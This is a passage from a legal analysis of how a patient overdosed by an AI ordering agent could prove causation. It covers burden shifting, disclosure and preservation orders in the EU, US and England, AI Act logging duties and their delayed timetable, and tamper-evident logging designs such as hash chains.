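Suppose that 100 patients' orders all pass through a model with a particular fault, and that 30 of these patients suffer an overdose. Suppose also that the fault never prevents an overdose, but neither side can prove this. The table shows how many overdoses the company would pay for under three rules if the parties have only the overdose rates as evidence. In the last column, each of the 30 patients receives a fraction of full damages, and the figure is the sum of those fractions.

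| Overdoses without the fault | Overdoses the fault caused | Paid for under the ordinary rule | Paid for under full reversal | Paid for under proportional damages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| 20 | 10 | 0 | 30 | 10 |
| 28 | 2 | 0 | 30 | 2 |

Full reversal is worst in the last row, where the company pays for 15 times the harm it caused. The ordinary rule is worst in the middle row, where the company pays nothing for 10 overdoses that were its fault. Proportional damages give the right total every time, but patients injured by the fault recover only part of their loss, and the rest of the money goes to patients who would have had an overdose anyway. The method also requires reliable error rates, which perhaps only the company can measure.

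Supporters of shifting the burden reply that defendants are best able to produce the proof. In *Summers*, the Supreme Court of California wrote that defendants are ordinarily in a "far better position" to show who caused the injury. As with the EU presumptions, this argument is persuasive only for facts the company can establish, such as which page the agent read and whether the check worked.

Fairness also supports reversal, regardless of access to evidence. If someone must bear the loss, it seems fairer to choose a careless company than a patient who has done nothing wrong. *Haft* adds that a business saves money by leaving out a safety measure and can spread the cost of accidents among its customers. The fairness argument depends on proof that the company was careless, so it supports a rule like *Haft*'s better than one that reverses the burden whenever AI is involved. A requirement that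 the breach probably caused the harm would also exclude cases like the one in the last row of the table.

Scholars disagree about whether shifting the burden of proof needs legislation. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, considers existing legal categories sufficient for most AI cases but lists proof of fault inside an opaque model among four gaps that need targeted reform. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, opposes most laws written for particular technologies because they become outdated and large companies help to shape them. He thinks the common law can adapt case by case. *Summers*, which involved a hunting accident, and *Haft*, which involved an unseen drowning, support his view because judges created both rules without legislation. But a court can rule only on the case before it, and both *Ybarra* and *Fairchild* limited their rules to narrow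 facts. A company deciding whether to keep its agents' logs therefore cannot tell from these cases how a missing log would affect its liability.

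## Court orders to disclose and preserve evidence

Presumptions and burden shifting help a claimant who lacks evidence. A disclosure order can help the claimant get it, for example by making the home-care company hand over its agent's log.

### Article 9 of the Product Liability Directive

Suppose the home-care company built its own agent and so counts as the agent's manufacturer. Under Article 9 of the European Parliament and Council's directive, the patient can ask a court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence "at the defendant's disposal". The patient must first present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible.

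The directive does not define plausibility, but the standard must be lower than proof, since a claimant who could already prove the claim would hardly need the order. A prescription, a label with ten times the prescribed dose and a hospital report should be enough against the home-care company. This evidence may not be enough against the model supplier, because it does not show whether the fault lay in the model, the web page or the check. The patient could first get the log from the home-care company, then use it to make a plausible claim against the supplier.

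The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate. Under Recital 42, this limit should prevent non-specific searches for irrelevant information and protect confidential material. A request for the log of the run that placed this order is therefore more likely to succeed than a request for every record about the agent.

A court can order a defendant to hand over existing files and, under recital 42, to create documents by compiling or classifying what it already holds. The home-care company might have to list every order from last year that exceeded the prescribed dose. It probably would not have to rerun the agent, because that would produce new evidence.

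The court may also require the company to present evidence in an accessible and understandable form, if the cost and effort are proportionate. An agent's raw log can be thousands of lines of machine-readable text, so a timeline would be easier to follow. The patient should still ask for the raw log, because whoever writes the timeline decides what to leave out.

The company can also request evidence if it shows that it needs the evidence to defend itself. For example, it might ask for the patient's medical records to find out whether another medicine caused the injury.

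### What refusal costs

If the company fails to disclose the evidence, the court must presume that the agent was defective, but it does not have to presume that the defect caused the injury. This gives some defendants a reason to refuse. Suppose the log shows the wrong dose passing through a broken check. Disclosing the log would help the patient prove both the defect and the causal link, while withholding it would create only a presumption of defect, which the company could still try to rebut.

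The patient could then try to use the separate presumption of a causal link, which applies when the damage is typical of the defect. But a court that presumes a defect because the company withheld its records does not know what the defect was, so it cannot easily decide which damage is typical. It might assume the defect that the patient alleged. The directive leaves this open, so it would help the patient to allege a specific defect, such as a check with no maximum dose.

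Recital 43 leaves several matters to national law, including further sanctions, evidence held by third parties, disclosure before trial and how specific a request must be. In France, for example, Article 145 of the Code of Civil Procedure allows a judge to order measures to preserve or establish evidence before any lawsuit, if there is a legitimate reason. The directive gives claimants no such right. The withdrawn AI Liability Directive would have allowed courts to order companies to preserve evidence and to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems to people who had not yet sued.

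### Trade secrets

A model supplier may object that its test results or training methods are trade secrets. Under Article 9, this objection does not automatically defeat a request. The court must consider the interests of everyone concerned and can order disclosure with safeguards. Recital 45 mentions restricting access to documents, limiting who may attend hearings, and releasing only redacted documents or transcripts. A court could, for example, let the patient's expert read the supplier's safety tests but keep them out of the public record.

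The EU's Court of Justice also refused to treat trade secrets as an absolute barrier to disclosure in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment was unfavourable. The GDPR entitles people subject to such decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved", but the credit agency claimed trade secrecy.

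The court held that the agency must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. A company that claims a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. National law may not impose a general rule excluding trade secrets from access.

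The court suggested that a company might explain how much different personal data would have changed the result, which resembles the but-for test. The home-care patient could ask whether the agent would have ordered a different dose if the record had contained a different weight. The patient could ask this before deciding whether to sue, because the right does not depend on a lawsuit.

But the right covers only decisions that significantly affect someone and rest solely on automated processing, so it would not apply if a nurse properly reviewed each order. It also concerns the use of personal data, so the company might not have to explain what the agent would have done with a different web page. The patient could still use the GDPR to get a free first copy of their medical records. The Court of Justice held in *FT v DW* (2023) that patients are entitled to this copy even if they want the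 records for a claim.

### American discovery and English disclosure

American litigants usually have wider access to evidence than Article 9 provides. Once a claimant has filed a complaint plausible enough to survive a motion to dismiss, each side can demand any relevant material, as long as the demand is proportionate. Privileged material, such as confidential legal advice, is exempt. The parties can also question each other's employees under oath before trial and subpoena companies that are not being sued. The home-care patient could therefore seek the model supplier's records without first making a plausible claim against the supplier.

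A party must start preserving evidence once it reasonably expects litigation. In *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg* (2003), a federal judge in New York explained that the party must then suspend its routine destruction of documents and put a "litigation hold" in place. Lawyers call the loss or destruction of evidence that a party should have kept "spoliation".

Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs lost electronic data. It applies if a party should have preserved the data for litigation, lost them because it did not take reasonable steps, and nobody can restore or replace them. What the court may do depends on why the party lost them:

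- If the loss harms the other side, the court may order measures no greater than necessary to cure that harm. It might allow the home-care patient to tell the jury about the missing log, for instance.
- If the party intended to deprive the other side of the data, the court may presume that the data were unfavourable, give the jury a similar instruction, or end the case in the other side's favour.

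The self-driving company AllRide received the harshest of these sanctions in a 2020 trade-secrets case. It had left automatic deletion of old emails running after a competitor sued it, and its staff had moved to an app with disappearing messages. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Sanctions* ended the case by ruling against AllRide. A home-care company that merely forgot to switch off automatic deletion would fare much better, because Rule 37(e) does not allow a court to presume that the log was unfavourable without proof of intent. In England, *Keefe* allows a judge to read the evidence against a company whose breach of duty made proof difficult, even without such intent.

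In an ordinary English injury claim, each side must make a reasonable search and disclose documents that damage its case as well as those that support it. A document is anything that records information, so an agent's log counts. Parties do not normally question each other's witnesses under oath before trial, which makes it harder to discover that the other side searched in the wrong place.

English courts can, however, order disclosure before a claim begins if both sides are likely to be parties to it and early disclosure is desirable, for example because it could avoid a lawsuit or save costs. The patient could use this procedure to get the log before deciding whether to sue. A court can also order a third party to disclose documents that are likely to support the applicant's case or damage an opponent's, if disclosure is necessary to deal with the claim fairly or save costs.

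### Crash data in Benavides v. Tesla

In April 2019, a Tesla drove through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 mph while its driver looked for a dropped phone. It hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo (Insurance Journal, 2026).

The claimants blamed Autopilot, the car's driver-assistance system, and wanted a package of crash data that Tesla calls a "snapshot". Tesla can use a snapshot to make a video of what a car's systems detected and commanded. The claimants started asking for crash data in May 2023, according to the *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025). Tesla found camera footage and diagnostic logs, but when it searched for the snapshot under the two identifiers it normally used for such files, it found nothing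 and concluded that the car had never sent one.

The claimants still did not have the snapshot after two hearings in 2024. That August, they obtained the car's computers from the Florida Highway Patrol. Their experts recovered the whole snapshot and found that the car had sent it to Tesla after the crash, so Tesla had possessed it all along.

The claimants accused Tesla of deliberately hiding the data and asked Judge Beth Bloom to enter judgment for them or to treat the alleged defect as established. In April 2025, Bloom found that Tesla had been negligent but was not persuaded that it had willfully withheld anything. For that reason, and because the claimants had the data three months before trial, she refused both requests, but she ordered Tesla to pay the related legal and expert fees. Tesla's lawyer described the company's handling of the data as "clumsy" but not improper, according to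 The Spokesman-Review.

Electrek's *Tesla withheld data, lied, and misdirected police and plaintiffs to avoid blame* (2025), a hostile account based on the trial transcripts, reports that the recovered data showed Autopilot was steering, the driver had not braked, and there was no record of an urgent warning to take over. The data also showed that the car's map marked the area as restricted for automatic steering. This supports a but-for argument, because Autopilot would not have been steering there if Tesla had programmed it to switch off in restricted areas. The jury found Tesla 33% responsible and returned a $243 million verdict, which Bloom upheld in February 2026.

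The claimants succeeded because police had kept a second source of the evidence. The home-care patient has no second source because the companies control the servers that the agent runs on. If the company says that it cannot find the log, the patient's expert has nothing to analyze. The patient would then have to ask how the company searched for it. American procedure suits this better because the patient's lawyer could question the engineers under oath.

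A large volume of documents can also be hard to use. In another Florida case, Tesla told the claimant in June 2025 that it had found no reports of incidents during testing. In July it produced 123,000 pages of reports, photos and other test material. A state judge found that Tesla had deliberately disregarded discovery orders (CleanTechnica, 2025). An EU court could at least have required Tesla to make the material understandable.

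### The order to keep ChatGPT conversations

The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023, and other news publishers later did the same. The publishers wanted to know how often ChatGPT had reproduced their articles, so they asked for its stored conversations. OpenAI normally deleted a conversation within 30 days if the user asked it to or had used a temporary chat.

In January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to order OpenAI to preserve every conversation. The publishers then argued that the company was deleting a significant number of them. On 13 May 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if a user had asked for their deletion or privacy law might require it (*In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, Wang, 2025).

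OpenAI (2025) objected that the order overrode the privacy choices of hundreds of millions of people, who used ChatGPT to discuss illnesses, relationships and business secrets. It argued that the publishers had implicitly conceded that at least 99.994% of the data was irrelevant to their claims. OpenAI already kept tens of billions of conversations and thought a sample of them would be enough. It also saw no evidence that people who used ChatGPT to get round paywalls were especially likely to delete their conversations.

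The last point matters because a sample of the remaining conversations, whatever its size, will understate the problem if users delete the relevant ones more often than others. Judge Sidney Stein called the point a "permissible inference" and upheld the order in June 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025).

OpenAI's duty to preserve new conversations ended by agreement as of 26 September 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) still required OpenAI to keep the data it had already set aside, except data from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. OpenAI also had to continue preserving logs from accounts linked to a list of web domains. The agreement did not affect either side's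 duties under Rule 37(e).

The parties then fought over disclosure. The publishers had requested 120 million conversations, and Wang ordered OpenAI to produce a sample of 20 million with identifying details removed. OpenAI argued that disclosure on this scale was disproportionate, but Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026 (National Law Review, *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*, 2026). In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

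The News Plaintiffs (2026) asked the court in July to sanction OpenAI. They alleged that OpenAI had deleted billions of conversations after the Times sued, continued deleting some after Wang's order, and falsely denied that it could search its logs. The first version of the 20-million-conversation sample contained more than 19 billion redactions, and Wang called it "unusable". The publishers want the court to find that the logs would have shown substantial and systematic copying. OpenAI replied in August that the publishers were trying to "rewrite history" and avoid proving their case, according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026).

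Even large publishers needed, by their own count, at least fourteen motions and eleven hearings to get this far. A single patient could not afford that, but should need much less. The log of the patient's own run concerns the patient, so the company can hardly withhold it to protect other people's privacy. Privacy becomes a relevant objection if the patient wants thousands of other runs to estimate how often the agent orders a wrong dose. A court could then order a sample with names removed, but the sample would have to keep the medicines, doses and weights that an expert needs.

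### What the home-care patient should request

Six items would help most:

| Item | Who probably has it | What it could prove |
|---|---|---|
| Log of the run | Deployer | Where the tenfold dose first appeared, and whether the check ran |
| System instructions, the standing text that tells the agent how to behave | Deployer | Whether the agent had orders to use approved sources or to query unusual doses |
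| Model version | Deployer and model supplier | Which model drafted the order, and whether the company had recently replaced it |
| Retrieved page, as it was that day | Deployer, publisher or a web archive | Whether the page gave the wrong dose or the model misread it |
| Settings of the automated check, with past changes | Deployer | Whether a maximum dose existed, and whether a working check would have stopped the order |
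| Earlier incidents and complaints | Deployer and model supplier | Whether the company could have foreseen the overdose, and whether such damage is typical of the defect |

The check's settings are probably the best evidence to request first. They are short, an engineer can read them, and they could establish a but-for cause without anyone having to explain the model. The retrieved page could show which company to pursue. If the page listed 50 mg and the agent ordered 50 mg, the model copied the dose correctly, and the patient should focus on the home-care company's check and choice of sources. If the page listed 5 mg, the patient has a reason to investigate the model. The model's unreadable weights are much less useful, and the supplier would fight hard to keep them secret.

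The patient should request the incident reports that engineers wrote at the time, not just the company's later account. Advice from the company's lawyers may be privileged. In February 2026, Judge Stein set aside an order requiring OpenAI to disclose its lawyers' messages about why it had deleted two training datasets, as JD Supra's *Privilege Preserved* explains. Privilege does not normally protect the underlying facts, so the home-care company could not hide a log simply by sending it to a lawyer.

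Sending the request quickly may matter more than how it is worded. In June 2025, OpenAI told the court that it normally kept data from its API, the service through which other companies use its models, for 30 days, and that business customers could ask it to keep nothing. If the home-care agent's model supplier had the same policy, it could delete its copy of the run while the patient was still in hospital. The patient's lawyer should write to both companies immediately, identify the order, and ask them to suspend deletion.

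A court cannot order a company to produce a log that it never kept. It also cannot penalize a company under Rule 37(e) for deleting data before the company had reason to expect a claim. Under the EU directive, a company could argue that a deleted log is no longer "at its disposal" and that the presumption for failing to disclose therefore does not apply.

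## Legal duties to keep logs

A disclosure order is useful only if the log still exists. Logging duties require someone to keep the log before any dispute arises. Whether such a duty would help the home-care patient depends on who must keep the log, what it must contain, how long it must be kept and who may see it.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act imposes logging duties only for systems it classes as high-risk. Some are high-risk because Annex III lists their use, such as credit scoring, recruitment or remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance, for example by their faces). Others are high-risk because they fall under a product safety law in Annex I, such as the one on medical devices. Under the Act, a system's "provider" is the company that develops it, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name.

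| Article | Who must act | What they must do | For how long | Who gets access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build a system that can record events automatically | The system's lifetime | Nobody under this article |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control | At least six months | Authorities, through Article 21(2) |
| 26(6) | Deployer | Keep the logs under its control | At least six months | Authorities, through a general duty to cooperate |
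| 18 | Provider | Keep the technical documentation | Ten years | Authorities |
| 21(2) | Provider | Give an authority the logs on a reasoned request | No period set | Authorities |
| 73(6) | Provider | Investigate a serious incident | No period set | Authorities |
| 86 | Deployer | Explain an individual decision | No period set | The person affected |

*Article 12* requires the log to help identify situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, help the provider monitor the system after release, and help the deployer monitor it in use. Mahale points out that none of these purposes requires a record of how the parts of one system interacted in one run. For example, a log might show that the home-care agent placed 400 orders last month and that its check stopped 6 of them. That would help the company monitor the agent but would not show where one wrong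 dose came from.

The Act specifies the minimum content of a log only for remote biometric identification. Those systems must record when each use began and ended, which database they searched, what input produced a match, and who verified the result. The Act has no such list for other high-risk systems, including those that decide who gets a loan, so the provider largely decides how detailed the log will be.

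The technical documentation must describe how the system's components feed into one another, so it might explain that every draft order goes to an automated check. It would not show whether the check ran for this patient. Yet the Act requires this documentation to be kept for ten years, 20 times as long as the minimum for the log.

Under the new Product Liability Directive, an injured person normally has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and the company responsible. A provider that kept its logs for only six months could delete them at least two and a half years before that deadline. The patient could argue that the logs should have been kept longer, because Springlex's *Article 19 Automatically generated logs* also requires a period "appropriate to the intended purpose". The provider would reply that data protection law limits how long companies may keep personal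 data.

None of these articles lets the patient read the log. An authority can demand it under Article 21(2), but the patient must still ask a court for disclosure. The duties help the patient mainly by making it more likely that a log exists to be disclosed.

### The gap in the timetable

Most of these duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For systems that are high-risk because of a product safety law, the date is now 2 August 2028. According to the recitals, the dates were moved because the necessary standards and national authorities were not ready. The delay covers Articles 12, 18, 19, 21 and 26, but Articles 73 and 86 have applied since 2 August 2026.

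Mahale argues that this leaves a gap of about sixteen months. A person can ask a bank to explain an AI-based credit decision, and a provider must investigate the causes of a serious incident, but the Act does not yet require anyone to keep the logs that would support the explanation or the investigation.

However, Article 86 requires less than a causal explanation. It entitles the person to learn what role the AI system played in the decision-making procedure and what the main elements of the decision were. Suppose a bank's agent refused a loan because it had retrieved someone else's debt records. The bank might comply by stating that it relied on the agent's score and that the applicant's debts were too high. It would not have to identify the retrieval error. The duty falls on the bank, as deployer, even though the provider may know much more about how the system works.

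It is also doubtful whether anyone can rely on Article 86 yet. The rules that define "high-risk" do not apply yet, and the amended Article 111(2) applies the Act to operators of older high-risk systems only if the design changes significantly after the high-risk rules take effect. Read literally, Article 111(2) would exempt a bank from both Article 86 and the logging duties for any system released before December 2027. A court might reject this reading, because Article 86 is formally in force and could then be used against almost nobody. Recital 39 describes the exemption as a grace period, mainly in terms of requirements and certification for providers. But a bank could still argue for the literal reading, so the main problem may be that nobody can use the right yet, rather than that there is no record to support it.

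Article 73(6) comes closest to protecting evidence of causation. After reporting a serious incident, the provider must investigate it, and must inform the authorities before altering the AI system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This should stop a provider from replacing a faulty model without telling the authorities. But the article does not expressly require the provider to keep the log, and deleting a log arguably does not count as altering the system. A provider could also invoke the exemption for older systems to avoid these duties.

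The 2026 amendment lets the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, order a company to retain all the data and documents needed to check its compliance with the Act. This power mainly covers systems built by the developer of the underlying model or by a company in the same corporate group. It would not cover the home-care agent, which runs on another company's model.

### The missing standard

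Laws often leave technical detail to standards. Under the AI Act, a company that follows an approved European standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. One might therefore expect a standard to specify what a log must contain.

Mahale checked the Commission's request to the standards bodies. Its section on logging is 32 words long and requires them to "cover all elements referred to in Article 12". The Act relies on the standard for detail, but the request for the standard refers back to the Act. Neither the Act nor the request requires anyone to record what a particular step read or produced.

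The standards bodies could still add that detail. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025), the two bodies responsible, adopted special measures to have the main AI Act standards available by the last quarter of 2026. The logging standard, prEN 18229-1, entered public enquiry on 28 May 2026, according to the Serbian standards body ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). Mahale reports that the enquiry ran until 20 August. The draft could change before publication. After publication, the Commission must review the standard and publish a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal before it creates any presumption, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. In September 2026, Mahale found no AI Act standard with such a reference.

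Some national standards bodies publish the draft's table of contents or sample pages, so its requirements are slightly better known than Mahale suggests. Mahale treats them as unknown because drafts at this stage are not public. The contents list in *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), from the German standards body DIN, includes a table of events to log and another of "traceability levels". The second table could be important because the Act uses "traceability" without defining it.

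The sample pages suggest that providers will still have considerable freedom in choosing what to log. According to the introduction to CEN and CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the draft links events to the purposes of logging and sets requirements for "how to determine exactly which events are logged". The German engineering association VDE lists risk management among the ways to identify those events. If the home-care provider recognised wrong doses as a hazard, it would probably have to log the doses. But it might not log a web page if it never considered that the page might be out of date, so the log would be weakest for dangers the provider had overlooked.

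A second standard may reduce this problem. The draft refers to ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard that includes "a supporting information model for logging of events", according to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*. This model could at least make log entries from different companies easier to compare. Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) noted that the standard had reached its final draft by June 2026 but was not yet finished. Companies may also follow neither standard if they can show in another way that they comply with the Act.

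### Is the home-care agent high-risk?

Annex III lists two uses close to healthcare: deciding who is eligible for public services, including health services, and sorting emergency patients by urgency. It does not list ordering medicines, so the agent is high-risk only if it falls under a product safety law.

EU medical device law is the most relevant. It covers software that its manufacturer intends for treating patients. An agent that only passes a doctor's prescription to a pharmacy is probably not a medical device. The home-care agent looks up dosing guidance and drafts the dose, which is closer to a treatment decision. Software that informs treatment decisions usually needs an assessment by an independent body, and a medical device that needs one is high-risk under the AI Act.

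The company would probably argue that it intended the agent only for administration, because the manufacturer's stated purpose helps determine whether software is a medical device. If it built the agent for its own patients, it might also rely on an exception for devices that health institutions make and use themselves. If either argument meant that the agent did not require an independent assessment, the agent would not be high-risk by this route.

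The company could also rely on the 2026 amendment, but that argument is weaker. Under the amendment, an AI system is not a "safety component" if companies use it solely for non-safety aspects of automation or convenience. However, it does count as one if its failure would endanger health, as a tenfold dose plainly would. This helps the patient only if the agent is part of a larger regulated product, such as an automatic medicine dispenser, because danger alone does not make a system high-risk.

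If the agent is a high-risk medical device, the logging duties will not apply to it until 2 August 2028. Even then, the exemption for older systems could cover an agent already in use. The exemption applies to the system's type and model, so the provider could keep supplying the same design to new customers without adding a log. Replacing the underlying AI model might be a significant enough change to end the exemption, but a minor update probably would not be.

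The Commission may also limit some of the Act's requirements, including the one on logging capability, for products whose own safety law gives equivalent protection. This power does not extend to the deployer's duty to keep logs under Article 26(6), but that duty has little effect if the agent does not have to produce logs.

Articles 73 and 86 would not help this patient much either. Article 86 covers only Annex III systems. For medical devices, the AI Act leaves the reporting of injuries to medical device law. That law already requires manufacturers to investigate serious incidents. Until they inform the authorities, it also prohibits them from altering the device in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. If the agent is a medical device, the patient now has some protection against tampering, but no right to a complete log.

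### When a missing logging function counts as a defect

Under recital 46 of the EU's Product Liability Directive, a court should presume that a product is defective if it lacks a logging function that EU or national law requires. The presumption applies only to safety rules that guard against the kind of harm that occurred. Logging rules should qualify, even if the company objects that logs do not prevent overdoses, because the recital specifically mentions missing logging functions and one purpose of an AI Act log is to identify dangerous situations.

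The presumption concerns only the product's ability to log, not whether a log survives. The table assumes the AI Act's duties already apply to the home-care agent.

| What happened to the log | Would the court presume a defect? |
|---|---|
| The agent had no logging function | Probably |
| The agent recorded the time of each order but not the dose | Only if the court decides that Article 12 required the dose |
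| The agent kept a full log, and the deployer deleted it after two months | Probably not, although the deployer broke Article 26(6) |
| The agent kept a full log, and the deployer deleted it after seven months | Not on this ground, and the deletion may have been lawful |

The lack of prescribed content matters most in the second row. The patient has a good argument that a log without doses is useless for identifying the most obvious risk of a system that orders medicines, so the presumption still has some value without a list of required contents. It is harder to argue that Article 12 required a copy of the web page or the exact text the model received, but those entries may be the ones that show whether the page was wrong or the model misread it.

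Even when the presumption applies, the patient must still connect the defect to the injury. The separate presumption of a causal link does not clearly apply, because an overdose is a typical result of a broken dose check but not of a missing log. The patient could instead argue that proving the link is excessively difficult without a log. The directive mentions technical complexity as a particular reason for such difficulty but does not exclude others. The patient would still have to show that a defect in the agent was a likely cause of the overdose.

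In the third row, the patient would have to rely on the rules about lost evidence, such as the one applied in the English case *Keefe*. Those rules concern the company's conduct after it had a record or should have made one, so they can help the patient even when nothing was wrong with the product's design.

### Vehicle recorders

Legislators have been much more specific about cars. Section 63a of Germany's Road Traffic Act applies to vehicles that can drive themselves but still have a driver who may need to take over. The vehicle must store its position and the time whenever:

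- control passes between the driver and the system
- the system asks the driver to take over
- the system has a technical fault

The usual retention period is six months, the same as the AI Act's minimum, but it rises to three years if the vehicle was in an accident. The vehicle's keeper must also arrange for others to receive the data if they need it to bring or defend a claim about that accident. A person injured by the car can therefore rely on a duty written with lawsuits in mind, while the AI Act gives the home-care patient no such duty to rely on.

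Section 1g of the same statute has a longer list for vehicles that need no driver. It includes speed, acceleration, the state of the software, weather conditions and commands received from outside the vehicle. The keeper must store these data after accidents and near-accidents, among other events.

United Nations vehicle regulations also specify what logs must contain. UN Regulation No. 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver steering. It requires a record each time the system switches on or off, asks the driver to take over, or begins an emergency manoeuvre. Each record must include the date and time and, where appropriate, the reason, and must make it possible to identify the software version. UN Regulation No. 160 covers crash recorders, which store data such as speed and braking from the last few seconds before a collision.

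A law that specifies what a log must contain does not guarantee that an injured person can get access to it. EU vehicle safety law requires crash recorders in new cars, but it provides for authorities to receive the data only for accident research and analysis. An injured person who wants to use the data in court must rely on national procedural law.

Recital 46 is more useful for these vehicles than for most AI agents. If a German car with automated driving did not store takeover requests, an engineer could find the omission by comparing the car's memory with section 63a, and the court would not have to decide what level of detail is "appropriate".

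The vehicle rules are easier to write because the main factual question after a crash is predictably whether the person or the system was driving. Even a perfect section 63a record shows little more than that. It does not show why the system failed to detect a pedestrian, just as a record that the home-care agent placed an order does not show why it chose the dose. A general-purpose agent can cause harm in too many ways for one short list of required log entries to cover. This is much less of a problem for an agent with a narrow job, such as ordering medicines, because a regulator can predict that the dose, its source and the result of the check will matter.

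### Records under other laws

Outside the EU, laws that require companies to keep AI-related records often have purposes other than explaining an accident.

California has one of the more useful rules, but it applies only to employment, so it does not help a patient. Since October 2025, state regulations have required employers to keep "automated-decision system data" for four years, eight times the AI Act's minimum. The term covers data that went into such a system and data that resulted from its use, so it could include both an applicant's CV and the score an agent gave it. The rule does not clearly cover every intermediate step.

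Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, required companies that use a high-risk system to keep its impact assessments for at least three years after they stopped using it. An impact assessment might show that the company knew its agent could retrieve outdated information. That could help prove carelessness, but not what happened in a particular run.

China's Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to keep logs of network operation and security incidents for at least six months. These logs might show that the home-care agent's server contacted a certain website at a certain time, but they need not contain the page or the dose. Chinese rules on labelling AI-generated content also require a service to keep logs for six months, but only when it gives a user content without a visible label at that user's request.

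South Korea's AI Basic Act has applied since January 2026. It requires companies that offer "high-impact" AI, a category that includes some uses in healthcare, to keep documents showing what they did to make it safe and reliable. These documents are closer to the EU AI Act's technical documentation than to logs. Singapore has no general AI statute, and IMDA's governance framework for agents is voluntary.

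The home-care patient may get more from older law on medical records. Section 630f of Germany's Civil Code requires those who treat patients to record the important measures and their results, and to keep the record for ten years after treatment ends. Patients can normally inspect it without suing. If the home-care company counts as a treatment provider, its record should still exist long after a six-month log is gone, and should show what medicine and dose the patient received. It would probably not show what the agent read or whether the automated check ran, because lawmakers wrote the duty for the decisions of doctors and nurses.

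## Finding the cause by reading a log

Even if the company hands over a log of the home-care run, the patient's expert must still ask whether anyone altered it, whether it is complete, and whether reading it can reveal what caused the overdose. An unaltered log can be incomplete, and even a complete, unaltered log may not show which of several errors was the cause.

### Has anyone altered the log?

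An ordinary log is a file that its owner can edit. A hash chain makes later edits detectable. It relies on a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. Changing a single digit of the text produces a completely different fingerprint. In the home-care run, the chain would work like this:

1. The logging software writes the first entry, which records that the agent read the patient's record, and computes its fingerprint.
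2. It writes the second entry, which contains the retrieved page, and computes a fingerprint of that entry and the first fingerprint together.
3. It continues in the same way, so the sixth fingerprint depends on all six entries.
4. It immediately sends the sixth fingerprint to an outside witness, such as a public register, which notes when it arrived.

If the company later changes the drafted dose in the third entry from 50 mg to 5 mg, the third fingerprint will no longer match its entry. The company could recompute that fingerprint and all the later ones, but the new final fingerprint would differ from the one the witness holds. The witness does not need to see any of the patient's data.

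This proves only that nobody has changed the entries since the witness received the fingerprint. The software may have written false entries or left events out. If it never recorded the result of the check, for example, the shorter chain is just as valid.

### Is anything missing?

Numbering the entries helps, because a log that jumps from entry 3 to entry 5 is missing entry 4. But software that skips an event and gives the next one the number 4 leaves no gap. The numbering is useful only if the people who might want to hide something do not control it.

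The company that runs an agent usually decides what to log and is also the likely defendant. Sardianos and colleagues describe the resulting record as "produced by the suspects". In their HANSARD design, independent programs record activity at five points that an agent must pass through to get anything done: calling a model, using a tool, messaging another agent, writing to memory and delegating a task. Each program numbers its own entries and links them in a hash chain, using digital keys that the agents cannot access. Deleting an entry therefore leaves a gap, but actions taken through an unwatched channel are never recorded, so they leave no gap.

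Before starting the system, the deployer would also publish a signed list of the records it will keep and for how long. A court could then tell whether a missing record was one the deployer had promised to keep, which would help it decide whether to apply the rules on lost evidence, such as the one in *Keefe*.

HANSARD also limits what an expert may conclude from each kind of evidence:

| Evidence | What it would support |
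|---|---|
| Someone's reading of an ordinary log | A hypothesis |
| A sealed log with proof that it is unaltered and complete | A description of what happened on the recorded channels |
| The same, plus tests that re-run the agent | A claim about what caused the harm |
| The same, confirmed by independent witnesses in different organisations | A claim that names a responsible person or company |

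These limits are stricter than those a civil court applies, since judges often infer causes from ordinary documents. HANSARD is also only a design that nobody has built or tested, and it leaves open whether companies could afford to run it.

Du and Chen built and tested their system, *Audita*. Each participant signs its messages and lists the earlier messages it acted on. At regular intervals, the system seals the messages and gives the same fingerprint of them to every interested party, such as the manufacturer, operator, insurer and regulator.

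Du and Chen tried to insert the same forged entries into this record and an unsigned copy. In the unsigned copy, the forgeries framed an innocent participant in all 450 trials. *Audita* rejected every forgery, and its verdicts did not change. It could not prevent deletions, but it flagged each one and identified the author of the missing message. It then reported a wider range of possible responsibility, which contained the true value in all 450 deletion tests.

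These results come from simulated incidents and depend on three assumptions: investigators can re-run the system exactly, participants influence each other only through recorded messages, and nobody steals a signing key. When Du and Chen moved 31% of the coordination to unrecorded channels, *Audita* missed some of the responsibility but did not assign anyone too much.

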